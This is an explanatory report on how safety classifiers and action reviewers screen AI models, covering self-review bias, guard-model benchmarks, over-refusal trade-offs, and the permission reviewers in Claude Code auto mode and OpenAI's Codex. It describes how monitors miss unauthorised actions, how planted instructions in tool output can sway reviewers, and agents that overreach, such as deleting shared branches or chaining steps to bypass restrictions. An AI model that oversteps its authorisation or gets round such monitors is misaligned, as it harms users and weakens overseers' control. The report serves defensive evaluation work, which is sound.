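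The bias also made the ratings less informative. The model rated a working code change above a broken one about 99% of the time in fresh conversations, but 89% of the time when it wrote and rated the code in a single response. Giving models more room to reason did not consistently help.

Telling a model that it had written something had little effect by itself. The bias came mainly from the action's place in the conversation, and it was strongest when the model had just produced the action itself. A provider can therefore avoid much of the bias by having the reply reviewed in a new conversation, even by the same model. The experiments mostly concern code and tools, although Khullar and colleagues saw a similar bias when models rated the harmfulness of essays.

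Differences in quality can't explain the bias, because the ratings compared were of the same action. *Play Favorites* (2025) warns that many comparisons lack this control. If a model scores its own answers higher than other models' answers, its answers may simply be better.

#### How independent a second model is

A screening model may make the same mistakes as the answering model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models' errors are more alike when the models come from the same developer or share a base architecture, and when both are accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities grow. These findings matter for companies such as Anthropic, which has screened one Claude model with a classifier trained from another.

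Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the cost of shared mistakes. The errors of their ten judge models had an average correlation of 0.21, which made the ten worth about as much as 3.5 independent judges. The standard formula for $n$ equally correlated judges gives the same result:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}=\frac{10}{1+9\times0.21}\approx3.5$$

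With the same correlation, two judges are equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones, so the second adds about two-thirds as much as an independent judge would.

Using a second model from another company may not be enough to make its errors independent of the first model's. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), two kinds of judge from different vendors tended to make mistakes on the same items, so passing cases from one to the other brought only small gains. This evidence mostly concerns grading and exam questions, and a screening model with specialised training may behave differently. Anthropic's probe and text classifier, for example, made partly independent errors.

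Alotaibi and Ahmed found that pairs of safeguards often failed on the same kinds of harmful request. Accounting for how readily the unprotected answering model complied with each request removed 71% of this association among pairs that didn't include a guard model. Other safeguards may therefore also be weak where the answering model is weakest.

The evidence on wrongful refusals doesn't clearly favour review by the answering model or by a separate one. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes a check based on the answering model's own internal safety signals. The check had an over-refusal rate close to zero on seven ordinary benchmarks, including mathematics, programming and science questions, and did better than Granite Guardian, a separate screening model. But *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) found that methods in which a model examines text for harm often refused safe prompts, and that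 over-refusal depended on the combination of method and model. Both findings can be right, because reading a model's internal signals is a different task from asking it to judge text.

Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that judges share. A provider could do the same with harmful and harmless requests, then choose the reviewer that adds the most to its answering model, which may not be the reviewer that scores best by itself.

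### A theoretical limit on weak filters

Screening models are usually much smaller than the models they screen. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that there can be models for which no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. They also proved that in some settings no efficient filter can recognise harmful outputs, even if it uses more computation than the model.

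The proofs rest on a common assumption in cryptography, that some problems can't be solved without a certain amount of computation. They also require the filter to accept most harmless prompts, since a filter that blocked every prompt would stop every harmful one. The proofs concern specially constructed models, whose behaviour Ball and colleagues call contrived, though they argue that weaknesses in computer security have often looked artificial until someone exploited them.

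The result rules out a guarantee that a weak external filter will work for every possible model. It doesn't establish how many harmful requests a filter will miss in practice or how many false alarms a provider must accept. A filter could stop 95% of harmful requests without contradicting the result.

Ball and colleagues conclude that filters without access to a model's internals can't make it safe. Probes have that access, so the theorem about prompts doesn't directly apply to them, though this doesn't prove that they work. The conclusion about filters also gives providers a reason to keep training the answering model to refuse, since its own judgement is the only check that can use everything the model has computed about a request.

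## How screening models compare on public tests

A provider choosing a screening model can't try every candidate with its own answering model, so it usually begins with public tests, which are collections of prompts or replies labelled harmful or harmless. The results depend heavily on which harmless items a test includes and on who labelled them.

### What the tests contain

Harmful items are fairly easy to collect. HarmBench and StrongREJECT each list a few hundred requests that a model should decline. BeaverTails has thousands of prompts with replies, which people labelled by type of harm. ToxicChat has real questions to a public chatbot, about 7% of them toxic.

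Useful harmless prompts are harder to find, because almost any screening model will allow a request for a cake recipe. A shopkeeper's question about which shoplifting methods to look out for is a better test, since it resembles a request for help with theft. XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues released in 2023, has 250 handwritten prompts of this kind, including one about Harry Potter's criminal history, and 200 harmful ones for contrast.

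XSTest soon became too easy for answering models. Llama 3 70B handled nearly all of its harmless prompts properly, according to Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, who made a much larger test in three steps:

1. Mixtral, an open model with few safety restrictions, wrote 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories, such as violence and privacy.
2. Mixtral rewrote each request as five prompts that were meant to be harmless but likely to be refused.
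3. GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro voted on whether each prompt was safe.

This produced 80,000 harmless prompts, and the team released 600 harmful ones. For a harder subset, they picked about 1,000 harmless prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models had refused.

### Equal F1 scores, different false-alarm rates

Most comparisons rank screening models by F1, which can be written as

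$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{correct blocks}}{2\times\text{correct blocks}+\text{false alarms}+\text{misses}}$$

Suppose two models judge 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless items.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful items flagged | 900 | 720 |
| Harmless items flagged | 300 | 40 |
| Recall | 90% | 72% |
| False-alarm rate | 30% | 4% |
| F1 | 81.8 | 81.8 |

Model A blocks more than seven times as many harmless items, which would make it unusable for a public chatbot, but its 180 additional correct blocks offset this in the formula.

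F1 also depends on the share of test items that are harmful. A model with a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5% scores 86.5 if half of the items are harmful, but 64.9 if only 7% are, as in ToxicChat. The model is equally good in both cases, so F1 scores from different tests are not comparable.

*Exstill* (2026) gives a real example of the first problem. Polyglot-DC2-Guard and a version of Qwen3Guard, each with four billion parameters, had F1 scores of 83.5 and 83.7 on English replies. But the Polyglot model flagged 9.8% of a set of harmless items, less than half of Qwen3Guard's rate. (This appears to be the Polyglot developer's own comparison.)

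### Two comparisons from 2026

Artificial Analysis produced *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* in partnership with NVIDIA, whose Nemotron screening models were among those tested, but says it carried out the analysis independently. All the models tested judged 7,232 prompts: 5,083 from ToxicChat, 1,699 from WildGuardTest and 450 from XSTest.

The comparison reports F1 and also plots recall against specificity, the share of safe prompts that a model allows. A specificity of 95% means a false-alarm rate of 5%. Some models caught more harmful prompts but also blocked more safe ones. Artificial Analysis concludes that no single model is best, and that a consumer chatbot should favour specificity while a clinical tool should favour recall.

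The headline score is less informative because it is the average of the three F1 scores, which gives each XSTest prompt about 11 times as much influence as each ToxicChat prompt. The comparison also covers only prompts, although many providers screen replies as well.

Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) tested 14 open models on 79,331 items in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR. They ranked the models by recall because they consider misses worse than false alarms. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from their published recall and precision.

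| Model | Parameters | Recall | False-alarm rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 4 billion | 84.0% | 46% | 75.6 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | 8 billion | 77.3% | 31% | 76.1 |
| Granite Guardian | 8 billion | 68.8% | 25% | 72.6 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 33.3% | 11% | 46.8 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 billion | 24.9% | 7% | 38.0 |

(A chart in the paper implies higher false-alarm rates for most of the models, but it doesn't fit the accuracy figures that the paper reports.)

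The model with the highest recall flagged nearly half of the harmless items. The two largest models missed 67% and 75% of the harmful ones but raised the fewest false alarms of the five. Flagging every item would have given an F1 of 70.7, higher than eight of the 14 models scored.

Much of the difference between Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard comes from their different thresholds for marking content unsafe. Qwen3Guard can label content "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial", and Harsh and colleagues counted "controversial" as unsafe. When they counted it as safe, Qwen3Guard's recall fell to 46.8% and its false-alarm rate to about 7%. At about the same false-alarm rate, gpt-oss-safeguard's recall was 24.9%. Qwen3Guard was still clearly better on this test, but it now caught about twice as many harmful items as gpt-oss-safeguard, down from more than three times as many.

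The paper also describes an inverse relationship between model size and performance, but its own correlation between size and recall is slightly positive (0.21) and could easily be due to chance. Size predicted recall poorly, and the results don't show that smaller models are better.

#### What counted as harmful

All of the harmless items and 73% of the harmful ones came from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of naturally occurring text. Harsh and colleagues labelled this text with toxicity scores from Perspective API, an older moderation tool, and called anything above 0.5 unsafe. About 78% of these items scored between 0.3 and 0.7, so most of the test was borderline. With the same verdicts, Qwen3Guard's false-alarm rate would have been about 25% at a cutoff of 0.3 and about 58% at 0.7.

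Toxic language is also different from a request for help with a crime. Llama Guard 4 caught 92% of the HarmBench requests but only 22% of the toxic text, and gpt-oss-safeguard caught 81% of the requests and 20% of the toxic text. The finding that larger models miss up to 75% of unsafe content is therefore mostly about offensive language. This difference is a weaker excuse for gpt-oss-safeguard, because it reads its policy at run time and the team had given it policies for the categories in the test.

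The wording of those policies may explain part of the result, because the score of a model that reads a policy depends partly on the policy. *Exstill* reports a perfect F1 on HarmBench for the same model.

### Do models that catch more harm have to refuse more?

Cui and colleagues compared how often 32 answering models refused harmful prompts with how often they refused the harder harmless ones. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 means that both rates rank the models in the same order. They conclude that most models become safer by refusing more prompts of both kinds.

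That is good evidence of a tendency among the answering models of 2023 and 2024, but it doesn't establish a fixed law, least of all for screening models. The correlation is across finished products whose developers had chosen different levels of caution. A better model can still reduce both kinds of error. In OR-Bench, for example, GPT-4 Turbo and the last version of GPT-3.5 Turbo both refused 12.7% of the harder harmless prompts, yet the GPT-4 models refused many more of the harmful ones.

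How the test was built probably strengthened the correlation too. Its harmful and harmless prompts came from the same rewriting process, so a model that reacts to their common style will refuse both. The team also chose the harder prompts because leading models had refused them, and acknowledges that this exaggerates the results. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* used different prompts and found almost no correlation across 21 models.

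When a model refuses more harmful prompts, it may also refuse more harmless ones, and how many more varies by model. When Cui and colleagues added an instruction to be helpful and safe, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused around 35% more of the harmful prompts and 55% more of the harmless ones. For Mistral Large, the increases were around 20% and 10%.

#### Testing the claim on screening models

In *No Free Lunch with Guardrails*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) argue that a system can't let less harm through without becoming less useful, blocking more harmless content or slowing down. They tested 22 set-ups, including commercial filters, open screening models and general models with moderation instructions, on five collections of attacks and five of harmless prompts. The researchers all work at Enkrypt AI, which sells one of the filters.

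Their scores show a trade-off, but a loose one. Ranking the 22 set-ups by their average on the attacks and by their average on the two most alarming harmless collections gives a correlation of about −0.47. In other words, those that did better on attacks tended to do worse on harmless prompts, with many exceptions. (Twelve of the 22 are four general models with three sets of instructions each, so the results are not independent.)

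With detailed instructions, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored at least as well as OpenAI's Moderation API on all ten collections, though it took up to twice as long. Enkrypt's filter beat the one from Guardrails AI on all ten and was also faster, which contradicts the claim even when speed is included. Enkrypt's interest in that result is a reason for caution, but both comparisons are inconsistent with a strict law. The results support the weaker conclusion that no set-up was best at everything.

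In *Safety-Flag* (July 2026), Yibo Hu tested general models acting as screening models and dedicated guard models on the same items. He took about 200 items from each of seven benchmarks, half of them harmful.

| General model | Harmful items missed | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.7% | 84.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.5% | 27.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 8.7% | 18.6% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 54.1% | 9.8% |

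The first three missed almost the same share of harmful items, but Llama flagged more than four times as many harmless ones as Qwen. Hu gives Qwen's result as indicative only, because he ran the model just once, with mixed numerical precision.

All four dedicated guards had lower false-alarm rates than the general models' average of 32.9%, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. ShieldGemma missed so many partly because its policy covers only four types of harm.

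### What the detectors respond to

A high score doesn't show that a screening model applies the rule it is supposed to enforce. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, an audit of guard models and activation probes. Their cases concern regulations on subjects such as data protection and healthcare. For example, a rule might require a company to delete personal data within 90 days, and the case might describe a company that kept it for 400 days. A detector that applies the rule should change its verdict when the rule changes.

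The team's own probe needed only ten labelled pairs of cases for each subject. They measured it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen lawful case, so 0.5 is chance. The probe scored 0.952 with the correct rule, 0.955 with no rule and 0.955 with a rule from a different subject, so it had learned what violations tend to sound like and wasn't relying on the rule.

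The same is true of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, which is unsurprising because they have fixed categories and never receive the rule. The result is more serious for LPG, the model with hidden reasoning that Li and colleagues trained to apply written policies. When Sadhu and colleagues replaced the violated rule with one that permitted the same conduct, LPG changed its verdict in only 7.1% of cases, even though it correctly cited the position of the relevant clause 91% to 95% of the time. A correct citation is therefore poor evidence that the model based its verdict on the rule.

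The team wrote 200 sets of two rules and two cases, so that neither the rule nor the case would reveal the answer by itself. For example, one rule might say that a company must delete records within 90 days, and the other that it must keep them for at least 90 days. A company that deletes its records after 30 days obeys the first rule and breaks the second, while one that deletes them after 400 days does the reverse.

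Random guessing gets all four combinations in a set right 6.25% of the time. LPG did so in 1.0% of sets, and Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard in at most 0.5%. A general model with eight billion parameters got 74.4% of sets right when allowed to reason step by step, but scored at chance when it had to answer in one word. The step-by-step result comes from only 40 sets, but that is enough to show that the task is solvable. It also supports the earlier evidence that written reasoning helps most when a policy departs from common ideas of harm.

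#### How recalibration changes the scores

At their default thresholds, the guards caught only 8% to 22% of the regulatory violations. Sadhu and colleagues then used ten labelled pairs to choose a new threshold for each guard, without retraining it.

| Guard model | AUROC | F1, original threshold | F1, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.908 | 15.8 | 80.4 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.875 | 12.4 | 71.5 |
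| HarmBench classifier 7B | 0.735 | 9.4 | 65.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.749 | 26.5 | 58.0 |

Qwen3Guard's AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, shows that the model already ranked most violations above lawful cases. Anyone who saw only its original F1 of 15.8 would have rejected a usable model. Flagging everything gives an F1 of 66.7 when half of the cases are violations, so the new scores for the last two guards are less impressive than they look.

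WildGuard flagged 75% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts in the audit. It was too strict on requests like the shopkeeper's and too lenient on regulatory cases, so no single threshold would correct both.

### Uneven errors

#### Language and dialect

Screening models that do well in English can fail in other languages. *SalamahBench* (2026) tested several of them on Arabic replies that people had labelled. Qwen3Guard caught 89.0% of the unsafe replies and PolyGuard caught 6.7%. PolyGuard was still 59.0% accurate overall, because 57.6% of the replies were safe and a model that flagged nothing would have been 57.6% accurate. Part of Qwen3Guard's lead may come from its strict setting, which makes it flag more.

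In *Exstill*, Llama Guard 4 scored 13 to 15 F1 points lower in English than a screening model a third of its size, and the gap was larger in other languages.

Less is known about how accurately screening models judge dialects. *SalamahBench* uses Qwen3Guard to compare the safety of answering models across varieties of Arabic. If replies in one variety seem less safe, the answering models may be less safe in that variety, or Qwen3Guard may judge it less accurately. Yibo Hu's results have no breakdown by dialect.

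#### Groups of people

His examples do include mistakes about groups. Llama 3.1 and Mistral both flagged a sentence in which someone describes coming out to their parents as hard but freeing. OLMo 2 let through a slur-free statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. The first mistake resembles the one OpenAI's early classifier made with "black women". These examples show that the problem persists, but he doesn't calculate error rates for each group, so we can't tell whose harmless messages get blocked most.

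#### Professional fields

The clearest case of false alarms falling on one profession is chemistry, where Anthropic's 2025 classifiers flagged many graduate-level questions. In regulated fields, the audit mainly found harmful content that the screening models had failed to flag. WildGuard classified prompts from finance, law and medicine at close to chance level.

Recall varies just as much between types of harm. Across the 14 models that Harsh and colleagues tested, average recall was 78% for suicide and self-harm but 43% for threats. A small model called EthicalEye caught 92% of profanity but 19% of violence. A games forum and a crisis service could both choose the wrong model if they relied on an average over all categories.

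### Weaknesses of the tests

#### Disputed labels

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) notes that safety datasets follow different policies, so their labels conflict, which makes both training and testing less reliable. Qwen3Guard's developers responded by adding a "controversial" verdict, which lets an operator decide how strict to be. The report scores each benchmark with "controversial" counted as safe and as unsafe, then keeps the better result, and *Exstill* follows the same practice. A provider can't pick the better setting afterward, because it has to commit to one before it knows what its users will ask.

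OR-Bench has a subtler labelling problem. Cui and colleagues compared their three-model vote with human judgements and found that the vote passed 16% of harmful prompts as safe. They estimate that if a tenth of the prompts had been harmful before the vote, about 1.8% of those that passed would be harmful. That would be about 1,450 of the 80,000 prompts, more than the harder subset contains.

The subset contains only prompts that several leading models refused, and models are more likely to refuse a prompt if it is harmful, so mislabelled prompts probably make up much more than 1.8% of the subset. Some refusals counted as false on the hardest over-refusal test may be correct.

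#### Test data seen in training

A model has an unfair advantage if its training data overlap with the test. Yibo Hu notes this overlap for WildGuard and the guard model Aegis on the benchmarks that share their names, and reports those results separately.

Outsiders often can't check whether a screening model's training data overlaps with the public tests. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of reasoning models, lists what developers have disclosed about their screening models' training data. For Llama Guard 4, it lists only "In-house Data", with no number of examples. YuFeng-XGuard was trained on 2.8 million examples, some of them also private.

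A test can also be easy for reasons unrelated to safety. Sadhu and colleagues found that on four of seven public compliance benchmarks, a model that only counted words and never saw the policy performed about as well as their probe or better. High scores on such tests are therefore weak evidence that a detector applies the policy.

#### Harm that the answering model would have refused

Most tests count every harmful request equally, but a screening model adds nothing by catching one that the answering model would have declined. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* separated the requests that the answering model declined from those it answered. In one set of 647 harmful requests, the model answered 340.

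| Screening model | Recall on refused requests | Recall on answered requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% |

Ordinary recall therefore overstates what these models add, by an amount that varies between models. gpt-oss-safeguard caught 55% of the answered requests, which was nearly the same as its ordinary recall and the best result of the four models. It came second to last in the comparison by Harsh and colleagues.

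#### The mix of harmful and harmless items

Half of the items in Yibo Hu's test are harmful, but in ordinary traffic the share may be one in thousands. Hu therefore also calculates which model would be best at different shares of harmful content. If 5% of items are harmful, and wrongly flagging a harmless item is as bad as missing a harmful one, the best choice is OLMo 2. It wrongly flags 9.8% of harmless items and misses 54.1% of harmful ones, so it would be wrong on about 12% of all items (0.95 × 0.098 + 0.05 × 0.541 ≈ 0.12).

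But this calculation leaves out not screening at all, which would give a loss of only 0.05. At a prevalence of one in 10,000, OLMo 2 would be worse than no screening unless a miss were more than about 2,100 times as bad as a false alarm. False-alarm rates in these tests are high partly because the harmless items are deliberately difficult. A provider can use the tests to discard weak candidates, but it needs a large sample of its own traffic to measure how many ordinary requests a model would block.

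## Reviewing an agent's actions before they run

Public tests of screening models mostly measure how well they judge text. An agent also runs commands, changes files and sends messages, and any of these can do harm before it writes a final answer. Screening that answer would be too late to stop the agent from deleting a database, for example, so a screening model, here called a reviewer, has to check each risky action before it runs.

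Two widely used coding agents have such a reviewer. Anthropic's Claude Code has auto mode, and OpenAI's Codex has Auto-review. In both, a model makes a decision the user used to make.

### Whether the user authorised the deletion

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a code repository. The agent listed the remote branches, which are on a server that colleagues may share rather than on the user's own computer. It picked out those whose names matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them.

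The command is not harmful in itself, since developers often delete branches. If this user had named the branches, the reviewer should have let the agent delete them. But the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only local branches. A reviewer that judged only harmfulness would have to treat the vague request the same way as one that named the branches.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides authorisation into the action, the object and the environment. "Clean up old branches" leaves all three open: whether to delete or archive, which branches count as old, and whether the shared server is included. The researchers wrote 32 versions of each of 69 tasks, including deleting stale branches, and gave them to five combinations of agent and model with no approval step. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which the agents acted,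 they changed the wrong thing or did more than the task required.

### Auto mode in Claude Code

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced auto mode as the default on several paid plans. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. In auto mode, a proposed action passes through up to four steps.

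1. Fixed rules apply first. Actions that only read or search go ahead, and so do those that a narrow user rule allows. An organisation can also forbid actions outright.
2. Edits to files inside the project go ahead without a check, because the user can review them later through version control.
3. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier. It gives a one-token verdict, with instructions to block if in doubt.
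4. If the verdict is to block, the classifier judges the same material again, this time reasoning before it decides.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, such as a command that deletes branches. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations, which might persuade the classifier that the branches are abandoned. It also withholds the output of the agent's tools, which might contain instructions planted by an attacker. In Anthropic's tests, including the explanations and tool output made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. When the classifier read only the tool calls, it missed the fewest such actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

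In the branches case, withholding tool output keeps the list of branches from the classifier, so it can't determine who created them. Anthropic has since given the classifier some facts about the repository, including any uncommitted work that a command might discard.

The classifier checks the action against more than twenty block rules, then against the exceptions, and then against the user's request. Anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Deleting the remote branches falls under the rule against irreversible destruction, and the user asked the agent to "clean up" without saying which branches to delete, so the classifier should block the command.

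After a denial, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach. It might list the branches and ask the user which ones to delete. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, the system hands the decision to the user. If no user is present, the process ends.

### Auto-review and sequence monitoring at OpenAI

Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where by default it can read files, edit chosen folders and run local commands, but not use the network. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewer that judges only requests to go beyond these limits. The reviewer would check the deletion of remote branches, which requires the network, but not the deletion of an ordinary file in a folder that Codex may edit.

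According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer reads the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, its tool calls and their output, and the proposed action. OpenAI withholds only the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also look up missing facts, though it rarely does, so it could find out who owns each branch, which Anthropic's classifier can't learn from the tool output. But misleading text in the tool output can also reach the reviewer.

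The reviewer approves or denies the request and gives a reason. It can approve a risky action if the user explicitly asked for it. After a denial, the agent must find a safer alternative or ask the user. The agent's turn ends after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. A user who thinks a denial was a mistake can approve that exact action for one retry. The reviewer takes this approval into account but can still deny the action if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

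Checking actions one at a time can miss a series of individually acceptable steps that leads to a result the user would have refused. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports failures of this kind during internal use of a model built for very long tasks. OpenAI paused access and added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions. If the agent seems to be bypassing a restriction, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user. After a false alarm, the session stays paused until the user resumes it, which could take all night.

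### Published error rates

| Reviewer and test cases | Number of cases | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, tool calls from Anthropic employees' sessions | 10,000 | 0.4% | – |
| Auto mode, real actions beyond what the user wanted | 52 | – | 17% |
| Auto mode, generated attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | – | 5.7% |
| Auto-review, real requests that users had approved | Not published | 0.9% denied | – |
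| Auto-review, generated actions beyond what the user wanted | Not published | – | 9.7% |
| OpenAI's sequence monitor | Not published | Not published | Not published |

The 17% figure is the most relevant to the branches, but it comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the test leaves out cases that nobody noticed.

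In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the classifier's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

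Auto mode's first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of the employees' 10,000 tool calls, or about 850. Adding the second stage cut this to about 40, or 0.4%, but raised the share of the 52 real cases that were missed from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 10,000 calls were reads or project edits, which skip the classifier. If many were, the false-alarm rate among the actions the classifier judged was higher than 0.4%.

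The 0.9% for Auto-review is the share of user-approved requests that the reviewer denied. It equals the false-alarm rate only if the users were right to approve every request. OpenAI reports that the reviewer missed 0.7% of generated attacks that planted instructions in material the agent read. Adding cases of destructive deletion and data tampering raised the miss rate to 9.8%, though OpenAI considers most of those missed cases not serious enough to block.

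OpenAI tested the sequence monitor by replaying a small set of earlier failures. It says the new safeguards caught considerably more of them and the ones still missed were of low severity, but it gives no numbers. It describes the first version as deliberately conservative and says it has kept reducing unnecessary interruptions, but doesn't say how many there were.

#### Cases designed to be ambiguous

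An outside test of auto mode found much higher error rates. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, wrote 128 requests in which the targets the user had authorised closely resembled others the agent should leave alone. They checked 253 actions the agent attempted. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the unauthorised actions and blocked 19.8% of the authorised ones.

Part of the problem was that 93 of the actions were project edits, which auto mode doesn't send to the classifier. But among the 160 actions the classifier did judge, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones. In the branch clean-up tasks, it let through 17 of 22 unauthorised actions and blocked 2 of 10 authorised ones. The researchers suspect that it reacts to how sweeping a command is, not to whether the user authorised that target.

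Ji and colleagues caution against comparing these rates with Anthropic's 17%, because they chose requests that are hard to interpret. The test also used a single answering model and the version of auto mode available in April 2026. It shows the classifier can fail badly when permission is unclear, but it doesn't measure how often that happens in ordinary work.

#### Judging what a command does

Even the full text of a command doesn't always reveal what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears old build files. What it deletes depends on a file in the project, so the same command can remove temporary files in one project and source code in another.

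A system called Caper runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and gives the reviewer a short report of the effects. It keeps the changes if the reviewer approves them and otherwise restores the earlier state. Its developers tested it on 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking tool destroyed a file, each paired with a matching task whose tool was harmless. Without the report, the reviewer blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks, and 17.6% of the dangerous ones still ended in harm. With the report, these figures fell to 1.0% and 7.8%.

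The team also replaced auto mode's classifier with Caper inside Claude Code, using the same underlying model as the reviewer in both cases. The share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. (The model was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, so the first figure doesn't measure auto mode as Anthropic runs it.)

This approach would help less with the remote branches. Caper can't undo effects outside the isolated copy, so it cuts off the network and reports only the attempt to connect. Even with a complete list of the branches a command would delete, the reviewer wouldn't know whether the user wanted them deleted.

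### Asking a person to approve everything

Without a reviewer, the agent has to ask the user before each risky action. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the difference with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Manual approval would have interrupted users 720 times, once for each action that went beyond the sandbox. Auto-review denied seven of those 720 requests. The agent then found a safer alternative for four and stopped to ask the user about the other three.

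If each approval took ten seconds, 720 of them would take two hours. Even if all seven denials were mistakes, they would have caused only four detours and three questions. A false alarm is therefore usually much less of a burden for an agent's user than for someone whose chatbot withholds an answer, although false alarms add up over a long task. The burden is greater when a false alarm stops an unattended job. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a denial by auto mode, but that figure doesn't show how many of the denials were mistaken.

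Frequent approval requests can also make people careless, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but this is weak evidence of carelessness because most of the commands are probably harmless. Better evidence comes from a study Anthropic commissioned, in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and each saw one prompt for a clearly dangerous command.

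The testers blocked 13.6% of the commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They blocked only six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, so a second check by these testers would have added very little.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than a developer whose code is at risk. Anthropic also gives no false-alarm rate for this study. The decline over a session is more convincing evidence of fatigue, because it comes from comparing testers under the same conditions.

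Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, and some may prefer manual approval for riskier work.

Many people avoid the permission prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's internal users let Codex run any command beginning with "python". If a reviewer raises too many false alarms, users could bypass it too. OpenAI accepted somewhat lower recall in a separate tool that reviews code because people bypass safeguards that are slow or noisy.

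Anthropic says that a 17% miss rate is a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip the checks, but arguably worse for those who review every action carefully. It recommends that people still check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. One Gusto engineer whom Vorwerck interviewed switches out of auto mode and verifies each tool call by hand when an agent works on production infrastructure.

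## Claude Fable 5 and the cost of a wide safety margin

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners who defend important software, and Claude Fable 5, which had extra classifiers, went to the public. By the next day, users were complaining that the classifiers reacted to harmless questions.

At launch, Anthropic announced classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train a competing one. When a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answered it instead, and the user got a notice. Anthropic warned that the classifiers would sometimes catch harmless requests, and said that fewer than 5% of sessions fell back to Opus 4.8.

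That figure is a share of sessions, so it isn't comparable with the 0.05% of queries that Anthropic's earlier system flagged. If every session had 20 requests, and each request had the same independent chance of being flagged, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of requests, or about five times the earlier rate. The real chances were far from equal, since a biologist might see a fallback in every conversation and a lawyer might never see one.

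### The safety margin

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to flag some requests that are probably harmless, so that only requests that look very clearly safe get through. Anthropic made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, and expected it to frustrate users.

A wide margin catches harmful requests that the classifier underrates. It also limits the damage from jailbreaks, because many unlock only one narrow behaviour, and if that behaviour lies inside the margin, it was probably harmless anyway.

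In a July post on the cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic divided requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it knows are legitimate |
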